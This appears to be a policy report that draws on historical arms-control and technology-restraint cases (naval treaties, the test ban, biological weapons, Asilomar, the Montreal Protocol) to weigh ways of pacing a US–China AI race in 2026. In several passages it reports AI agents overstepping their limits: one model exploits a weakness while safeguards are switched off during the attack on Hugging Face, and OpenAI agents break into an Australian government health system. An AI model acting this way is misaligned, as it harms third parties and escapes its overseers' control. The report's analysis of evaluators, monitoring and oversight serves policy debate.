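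Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that governments sign treaties to endorse what they have already decided. Britain, for example, had told its armed forces in 1919 to budget on the assumption that no great war would come for ten years. But a government that wants to save money on battleships still has to know that its rivals will do the same, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gave Britain that assurance.

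The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed in those instead. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on them. Another succeeded in 1930, but the Japanese prime minister who had pushed the deal through was shot for it by a nationalist and died months later. In January 1936 Japan demanded parity, did not get it and walked out. The Los Angeles Times cheered, "So now for a naval race!" The following month, rebellious soldiers murdered the finance minister, Takahashi, who had said he would resist naval spending with or without a treaty, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. The last efforts to limit navies collapsed in 1938, when Japan would not give assurances about the size of its new battleships.

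The naval race stopped without a war between the racers, but it started again once the reasons for stopping were gone. In the 1920s, politicians thought that cutting spending on warships would bring prosperity. By the mid-1930s, Dingman writes, they thought the opposite, and their careers depended more on economic recovery than on naval limits. American politicians today are closer to the mid-1930s position, because so much of the economy depends on AI spending.

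### What the Cuban crisis changed

The test ban is the best evidence that a near miss can bring rivals to agree, because much the same treaty was on offer before and after the near miss.

Public anger preceded the pause in nuclear testing. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo exploded with two and a half times the expected force, and the fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The National Park Service describes a worldwide backlash. From late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for nearly three years, without a treaty or inspectors, while they negotiated. The talks stalled over inspection. According to Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, the Soviet government thought inspectors would be spies, while American generals expected the Soviets to cheat and suggested they might test bombs behind the moon.

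The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961. That month, President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on only atmospheric tests, which nobody could hide because the debris drifts across borders. The Soviet Union refused, and the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962. In October of that year, the two superpowers came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. After giving up on a complete ban, negotiators in Moscow took ten days to agree on a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The superpowers signed it a little over nine months after the Cuban crisis.

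Glenn Seaborg, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought the Cuban missile crisis had made Kennedy "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known" (quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation). Other things also changed between 1961 and 1963. Both sides had just finished enormous series of tests, so each had less to lose by stopping, and the public had spent two more years worrying about fallout. The near miss probably determined when the two sides agreed to a test ban, but a ban was possible only because compliance was easy to check.

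The treaty protected people from fallout but did little to slow the arms race. Article I, in the text published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO, 1964), forbids an underground test only if radioactive debris leaves the country that carried it out. Kennedy won over his generals by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Underground testing then increased, as EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* notes, and continued for three decades. With the fallout gone, the public lost interest, and Kimball and Boese think this reduced the pressure for a complete ban.

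The same could happen with AI. If companies improved their test environments enough that no agent broke into anyone's computers again, voters would have little to be angry about, and research inside the companies could continue as fast as before.

### A ban on weapons that one side did not want

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not follow a biological disaster. President Nixon had already renounced such weapons in 1969. They were slow and unpredictable, the United States had nuclear weapons to deter anyone who used them, and cheap germ weapons might help poorer countries more than they helped America. (A nerve gas test in Utah had killed thousands of sheep the year before, which turned the public against chemical and biological weapons alike.)

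The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviets signed the convention and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and hid the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, defected to the United States in 1992. He later wrote that he and his colleagues had been sure the Americans were cheating too, and that he changed his mind only after visiting American sites.

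If Alibek's colleagues really believed this, some of them were in an assurance game without knowing it. Inspections might have corrected their mistake. Other Soviet officials presumably wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did, and inspections would have made cheating harder for them.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The disaster didn't stop the Soviet biological weapons programme, which continued for more than a decade. The government blamed tainted meat, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

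### Scientists who stopped before anyone was hurt

In July 1974, before anyone had fallen ill from the work, Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments in recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms. One fear was that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer. Researchers held off until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where about 150 people agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to the estimated risk. The riskiest experiments stayed off limits, and many others had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory.

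Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* says that people once considered the conference the gold standard of self-regulation in science. Critics have since pointed out that the feared dangers were exaggerated and that the participants were pleased to have kept the government from regulating them. The second criticism matters less than it seems, because scientists can want to avoid both an epidemic and regulation. Within about a year, the National Institutes of Health also turned the conference's advice into binding rules for the research it funded.

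Homeland Security Newswire doubts that AI companies can do the same, because scientific rivals can restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. The race to make human insulin in bacteria is a partial test, since it began shortly after Asilomar and the product had a large market. The rules for human genes were so strict that a Harvard team took its experiment to a military laboratory in England. The new company Genentech won in 1978 by building the gene from chemicals, which the American rules did not cover. The rules therefore held despite the money at stake, but the winner had found a way around them. Officials also relaxed the rules over the next few years as the fears faded, so nobody had to follow the strict ones for long while the commercial cost of doing so grew.

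Restraint on editing human embryos has lasted longer. Many countries already banned starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A third child was born later. A Chinese court sent He to prison for three years, and China later made the practice a crime. Nobody is known to have repeated the experiment. China punished one of its own scientists for being first, which counts against the claim that Beijing never gives up a lead. But this lead was easy to give up, because screening embryos already lets most couples avoid passing on a serious inherited disease and there was no large market to lose. A market may now be developing, as American start-ups began raising money in 2025 for research on editing embryos.

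### DuPont's change of mind

Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, disputed the evidence for years. It cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely. Substitutes would cost more, so hardly anyone would buy them while CFCs were legal.

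In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans and seemed likely to go further, which would have left American producers at a disadvantage against European ones. Competition had discouraged each firm from changing alone, but American firms now had a reason to want limits that bound everyone. A worldwide limit would also create a market for substitutes, which DuPont thought it could have ready in about five years.

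The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. British scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates set it aside because nobody could yet explain it. His account suggests that the treaty was not a response to a disaster. Stronger evidence arrived in 1988, and DuPont then promised to stop making CFCs. Governments agreed on a full phase-out in 1990.

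Compliance was easy to check, too. When someone started producing a banned CFC again in the 2010s, scientists noticed it in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards.

CFCs brought DuPont about $600 million a year, roughly 2% of its sales. Anthropic earned that much, adjusted for inflation, about every ten days in the third quarter of 2026, and it has no other business. A company in DuPont's position could support a ban on its product and survive, but an AI company could support only a limit that left it something to sell.

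### What famous successes can't show

In all six cases, people agreed to hold back before the technology itself had caused mass deaths, except perhaps battleships, since the Anglo-German naval race helped bring on the First World War. This counts against the strong claim. But if near misses and visible damage count as disasters, agreement followed a disaster in four of the six cases: the naval treaty, the test ban, the Montreal Protocol and the response to He Jiankui. The strong claim needs a threshold, or its defenders could call any scare a catastrophe afterwards. A testable version could be, for instance, that the United States and China won't sign a binding limit on AI development until an AI system has killed at least a thousand people.

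The parties completely gave up only what they did not much want or could soon replace, and even then the Soviets cheated. When they valued something, such as sea power or better warheads, they limited one form of it and competed in another. Recombinant DNA was also valuable, and scientists accepted precautions instead of a ban. Accepting precautions is closer to what Amodei means by pacing, though nobody at Asilomar feared that a rival would use a seven-month delay to take over the world.

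The cases are also a biased sample, because historians write about treaties that countries signed. Failed attempts are less familiar, such as the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in 1932 and broke up after Germany left. A longer list would also include technologies that countries slowed down at home without any treaty. The Effective Altruism Forum post *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* uses American nuclear power as an example of regulation stopping progress in one industry while the rest of society carried on. That industry involved billions of dollars, but utilities could burn coal instead, and they had stopped ordering reactors, largely because of cost, before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

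None of the six cases had a combination like AI's, shown in the table's last row: a huge gain from continuing, no good substitute, and poor means of checking. The test ban comes closest in one respect, since the valuable part of testing was also the part that outsiders couldn't see, and the negotiators left that part out of the ban.

### The near misses of 2026

AI has already caused several scares. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government health system in June. The journalist Siobhan Kennedy reports in *Comparing 2026 AI race to 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis* (2026) that OpenAI did not discover this until August or tell Australia until September. She quotes the researcher Zilan Qian, who asks what would happen if an American AI agent hacked a Chinese website next. The US government would have to convince the Chinese government that nobody had ordered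 the attack.

A different kind of incident came closer to an armed clash. In the spring of 2026, during American strikes on Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public and secret information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which officers trust, and sent it out. Troops and aircraft were preparing for an operation to board the ship when officials looked at the report more closely, according to CNN, as relayed by the Slovenian outlet 24ur. Biddle (2026) complains in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* that the industry and the press were too busy with rogue AI to notice.

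One of CNN's unnamed sources said the report almost started a war, which may be an overstatement. In 1993 American intelligence claimed, without help from AI, that the Chinese ship Yinhe was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks and inspectors found nothing. China was furious, but no fighting followed. Boarding a ship by force during a war is riskier, though, and a chatbot can help an analyst produce convincing errors much faster.

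The two governments did respond. In September, about ten weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, they agreed on the incident channel and on speeding up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's risks when the two leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the meeting includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement in writing in 2024, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

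The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, nearly eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed the test ban treaty in August. On that schedule, an AI hotline is early, and a treaty would not be due until about April 2027. It is therefore too soon to say that the warnings of 2026 have failed.

Other signs are less encouraging. Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted a treaty after spending thirteen days wondering whether they were about to start a nuclear war. Trump still opposes anything that would "control or stifle" AI, VOA reports. His government tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in the week he met Xi. Members of Congress proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed halting advanced development, but in late November a Democratic representative was still pleading for Congress to act before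 2027. Even the hotline was unfinished. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asks what counts as an "incident" and who will sit at each end of the line. It also quotes the Brookings Institution's Kyle Chan, who thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

So far the response in AI looks more like what followed the lesser scares of the Cold War. In 1968 an American bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland, and the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock. In 1979 a training programme made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack, and engineers moved such training to a separate site. Both changes were sensible, but neither slowed the arms race, and better test environments and a hotline won't slow AI development either.

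### The kind of disaster that would slow the race

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that AI mistakes will keep killing people "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Chatham House also thinks a crisis could break the deadlock. But the worst nuclear disasters in history, the American bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, sped up the arms race. Stalin responded by giving the Soviet bomb project almost unlimited resources. This happened even though, according to BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, many people, including members of the elite, saw nuclear technology as a threat to humanity's existence and debated putting it under international control. The American plan for international control failed, and the first treaty to limit the competition came almost eighteen years after Hiroshima.

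Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked and that a country without one was at the mercy of a country that had it. Fallout and the Cuban missile crisis showed that the bomb could also kill the people who owned it. An AI disaster that looked like a successful attack would have the same effect as Hiroshima. If Chinese AI agents shut down American power stations on Beijing's orders, Congress would pay for faster AI development.

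A disaster would slow the race only if it convinced leaders in both countries that their own systems could harm them in the same way. Leaders are less likely to conclude this if they can blame a single careless company. Townhall's *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure* (2026) argues that engineers caused the attack on Hugging Face by switching off safeguards and letting the test continue after they saw a model exploiting a weakness. Townhall is a partisan outlet, but its point about the engineers is fair. Still, anyone who accepts it as the whole explanation will want the engineers punished and will see no reason for rival developers to slow down.

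For a disaster to stop the race, governments would also have to be unable to hide it or blame it on each other. The Soviet government could lie about Sverdlovsk because all the deaths were in one closed city. If American marines had boarded the Chinese ship and people had died, each government would have blamed the other, and the chatbot's role might not have come up until months later.

In a disaster that meets these conditions, an American company's agents might spread through hospital computers in both countries while trying to finish an ordinary task, causing several hundred deaths. The records would show that nobody ordered it, and a leading Chinese developer would admit that its own agents had come close to doing the same. Because fear fades, the two governments would still need a limit they could agree on quickly, as Kennedy and Khrushchev had in 1963.

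An accident frightening enough to produce an agreement may not come before one from which nobody recovers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the yearly chance is 10% for the frightening accident and 5% for the unrecoverable one. The unrecoverable accident would then come first about one time in three. If companies got better at containing ordinary accidents and the 10% fell to 5%, most years would be safer, but the unrecoverable accident would come first half the time.

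## What would make restraint hold

If companies and governments race because racing pays, restraint will last only if something changes the payoffs. The proposals for doing so differ in whose consent they need:

| Instrument | Who has to act | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Embedded evaluators** | The companies | Rivals learn of cheating sooner |
| **White House accord** | The companies | Very little so far |
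| **Antitrust exemption** | One government | Companies can agree on limits without being sued |
| **Pacing law** | One government | Racing brings penalties at home |
| **Checks on computing power** | One government at home, both for a treaty | States learn of large secret projects |
| **Joint limits** | Both governments | Neither falls behind by holding back |
| **Threat of sabotage** | Either government, without the other's consent | Racing alone is less likely to succeed |

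### Inspectors inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders usually tested an AI model just before its release. As Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which began much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, wants evaluators to work inside AI companies while models are still in training.

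In October, Anthropic gave six people from the AI evaluator METR company hardware, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Some others, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

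OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, under what *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls "scoped rules of access". OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

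Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, employees who fear being fired for talking to evaluators will tell them less.

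How long a company can race undetected matters a great deal in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and inspectors can shorten that time only if they report how fast the company is advancing. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI's evaluators will study alignment, monitoring and safeguards. None of them is assigned to measure how fast OpenAI is advancing, so Anthropic could read all their reports and still not know whether its main rival was holding back.

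METR measured Anthropic's speed in the autumn, in a separate project with looser redaction terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster.

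The evidence that would reassure rivals could also help them race. Using the same inspectors at several companies might avoid this problem. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle measure both and publish only whether each was keeping to an agreed limit. Neither company has asked it to do this.

A team of six is also very small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents.

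Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, Accenture, has more staff but less independence. Besides being paid by Anthropic, it has run a joint business group with the company since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against such commercial ties. (It also describes the $1 billion over five years as what each of the two companies expects to invest in AI safety, not as a fee from Anthropic to Accenture.)

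### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Trump. It calls for four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

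In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former US official who negotiated binding security agreements with companies contrasts the accord with those agreements, which by law had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord's signatories say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and they use "will" only when they promise to meet regularly to set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the signatories have no common auditor and no single method of testing. The accord also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so a company could comply fully and still race.

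OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four evaluators, so the accord has had some effect. But Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. A weak joint promise can therefore do some harm by giving a company an easier standard to meet.

### Letting competitors agree

Companies that want to promise each other more than this risk breaking antitrust law. In the United States, customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so even a small chance of losing in court can outweigh the benefit of an agreement. NDTV Profit reports that the waiver Amodei wants would cover only cooperation on safety, and that the government might help arrange the talks.

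The Defense Production Act already offers a model for a pacing agreement between AI developers. It lets the US government sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors and gives those who follow it a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. Officials have to supervise the talks, which would partly answer the charge that a pacing agreement is a cartel. Congress could also make an AI exemption expire after a few years.

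An exemption only removes a reason not to agree. If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, each would still gain by breaking the agreement. They could follow the example of the West Basin's water users and sign a contract that takes effect only once all the leading developers have joined. Courts could then enforce it against the companies that signed, but not against a newcomer that hadn't.

### Amodei's five principles

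A law can bind newcomers too. In November, Amodei outlined five principles for one, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises:

1. Companies must assess the risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally.
2. Independent testers must examine models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
3. Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators.
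4. Companies must wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successors.
5. Companies must meet safety thresholds before they advance their models further.

The first three principles make danger easier to see, and the government's power to block a model gives companies a reason to care about what the testers find. The last two directly affect the speed of development. By the formula used earlier for Anthropic's 14-day wait, a 90-day wait would delay the next generation by 15 days if the new model made research 20% faster, and by 45 days if it doubled research speed. All American companies would face the same delay, so none would gain on the others by being less careful.

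The weak point is the definition of a new model. A company could keep improving a model that had already completed its waiting period and claim that the rule didn't apply. thezvi has a similar worry that companies could game their risk reports under the first principle. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and kept another that it follows in practice.

Critics quoted by Common Dreams think the principles would not stop the most dangerous advances. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. But even Amodei's milder version may not pass soon. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* says the incoming Democratic majority in Congress improves its chances, but that Trump could veto it. Overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

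### What the law already requires

States and the European Union have acted before Congress. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require audits from 2028. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

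None of these laws limits the pace of development, but a later law could attach their penalties to a limit. If a company would gain $5 billion by breaking that limit and had a 50% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $10 billion to make cheating unprofitable on average.

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in as revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's maximum is generally 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or roughly $2 billion for Anthropic at that quarter's rate. Better inspection would reduce the fine needed to deter cheating, since a company certain to be caught would need to face only half the fine of one with an even chance of being caught. The power to block a model may deter more than either fine, because it can take away the whole gain from cheating.

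Lawsuits can add to the cost. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". According to thezvi, Amodei wants any new law to leave companies liable for the harm they cause, so that a company could not escape a lawsuit just by filing the right reports.

### Counting chips

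A treaty needs checks that work between governments that distrust each other. Computing power is the natural place to start, because advanced AI chips come from a few factories and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors would need to know how many chips each country has, where they are and what they are used for.

Chipmakers could register each chip when they sell it. A chip can also help prove its location by answering a signal from a computer whose location is known. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. According to thezvi, Amodei supports the Chip Security bill. The version introduced in Congress in 2025 would require location checks on exported chips.

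It is harder to tell what a chip is doing. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. The owner would keep records of its training runs, and inspectors could repeat small parts of a run to check that it produced those weights. Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. If a secret run used 5% of a country's registered chips, a random check of 100 would miss it less than 1% of the time.

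The calculation fails if the secret run uses smuggled chips that nobody registered. A limit on training runs also weakens as methods improve. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability halved every year, after three years a run at the limit could achieve what would take eight times the limit today. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and each cut would need a new agreement.

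### Why a rate is harder to count than missiles

Amodei suggests the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, as a model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, according to The New Indian Express. The first agreement, in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers. It did not limit the number of warheads inside each missile, which satellites could not see, and both sides added more warheads.

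Like the warheads, a rate of self-improvement is harder to observe than the launchers. It is the difference between how fast a company's models are improving and how fast they would have improved without AI's help. Researchers have no agreed unit for the actual speed, and nobody can observe the hypothetical one.

Even an estimate made from inside a company can be imprecise. After an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. If a treaty had capped the increase at 2 times, METR could not have said whether Anthropic had broken it. By contrast, employees who used the most capable internal model thought, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive.

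METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speedup, so inspectors who only counted chips and measured training runs could have missed it. Checks on computing power can reveal a huge secret project, but they are a poor measure of how fast AI is advancing. A cap on computing power would still slow research.

The waiting period avoids much of this problem because inspectors would check when a model finished training and which models the company's researchers used afterwards, rather than measure a rate. Those records are on the company's computers, so inspectors would need access inside the company. The US government could require American companies to allow this now, but the Chinese government would have to let foreigners or an international body into Chinese companies.

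### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a way to restrain a state that won't accept inspectors. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that no great power will let another build an AI that could dominate it. The threatened power would first spy on the project, then disrupt it with cyberattacks, and in the extreme case bomb its data centres. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They want states to make the threat explicit and agree on its limits, so that nobody starts a war by mistake.

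The threat of sabotage lowers the payoff from racing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma table at the start of this report, a country gets 4 by racing against a pacing rival and 3 by pacing. Suppose sabotage would reduce that 4 to 1. If the chance of sabotage is above one in three, the country does better to pace as long as its rival does, and the dilemma becomes an assurance game.

Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack that everyone can see, whereas Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires a state to act before its rival succeeds. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, 2025) argues that spies might miss a breakthrough, or mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance and provoke a needless attack. METR's margin of error was wide even with Anthropic's cooperation, which a foreign intelligence service would not have.

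The threat of attack also gives states a reason to hide and scatter their data centres, which would make every other form of checking harder. A state whose data centres had been bombed might retaliate instead of giving up. Katzke and Futerman treat this threat as a reason not to race, which seems a sounder use of it. Governments should expect that a rush to build superintelligence may provoke sabotage, but they would be unwise to rely on sabotage to keep the peace.

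### Starting with one country

In 2026, the AI Futures Project published a more cooperative plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It describes an international effort to pace frontier AI development as part of a wider set of policies, with governments coordinating before they pass serious rules at home. The group's later piece, *How to pace the US frontier*, suggests that it may be good to begin with American regulation instead.

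There is a good case for regulating American companies before reaching an agreement with China. A government that already has inspectors and waiting periods at home knows whether they work, and can offer to let a rival verify them. It could also keep a promise to China, which it can't do without power over its own companies. The drawback is that American companies would slow down first, so the limits would have to be mild enough for them to stay ahead until China joined.

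### Governments that race and lobbyists who call

Someone who thinks the race is structural will object to this whole list. Nearly every enforceable measure on it needs a government, and governments are competing too. They also listen to the companies they would have to restrain. According to The New Indian Express, a plan for an industry self-regulator failed in August after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI each telephoned Trump. If three calls can stop a body the industry would have run itself, a law with real penalties looks unlikely. That leaves voluntary commitments, which companies can abandon when keeping them starts to hurt.

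This objection is strong against joint limits, which would require the United States and China to hold back at the same time. It is weaker against rules within the United States, where states can pass their own laws. California, New York and Illinois have done so while the president was promising to win the race. State legislators are not responsible for the military balance with China, and no developer can easily give up its customers in three of the largest states.

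The lobbyists don't all want the same thing, either. Amodei is asking for a law that Anthropic's rivals would have to obey, much as DuPont came to favour limits on CFCs that applied to everyone. A divided industry gives politicians more freedom to choose. Anthropic also hasn't obviously bought the government's favour, since the Pentagon blacklisted it in March.

Congress can override state laws, which is their one serious weakness. In 2025 some politicians tried to stop states from regulating AI without replacing their rules with federal ones, and Amodei publicly opposed the attempt. He now wants any federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let federal law replace state rules only on the specific safety matters it covers. If Congress instead overrides the state laws and leaves only the White House accord in place, the structural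 objection will have proved correct for the United States as well.
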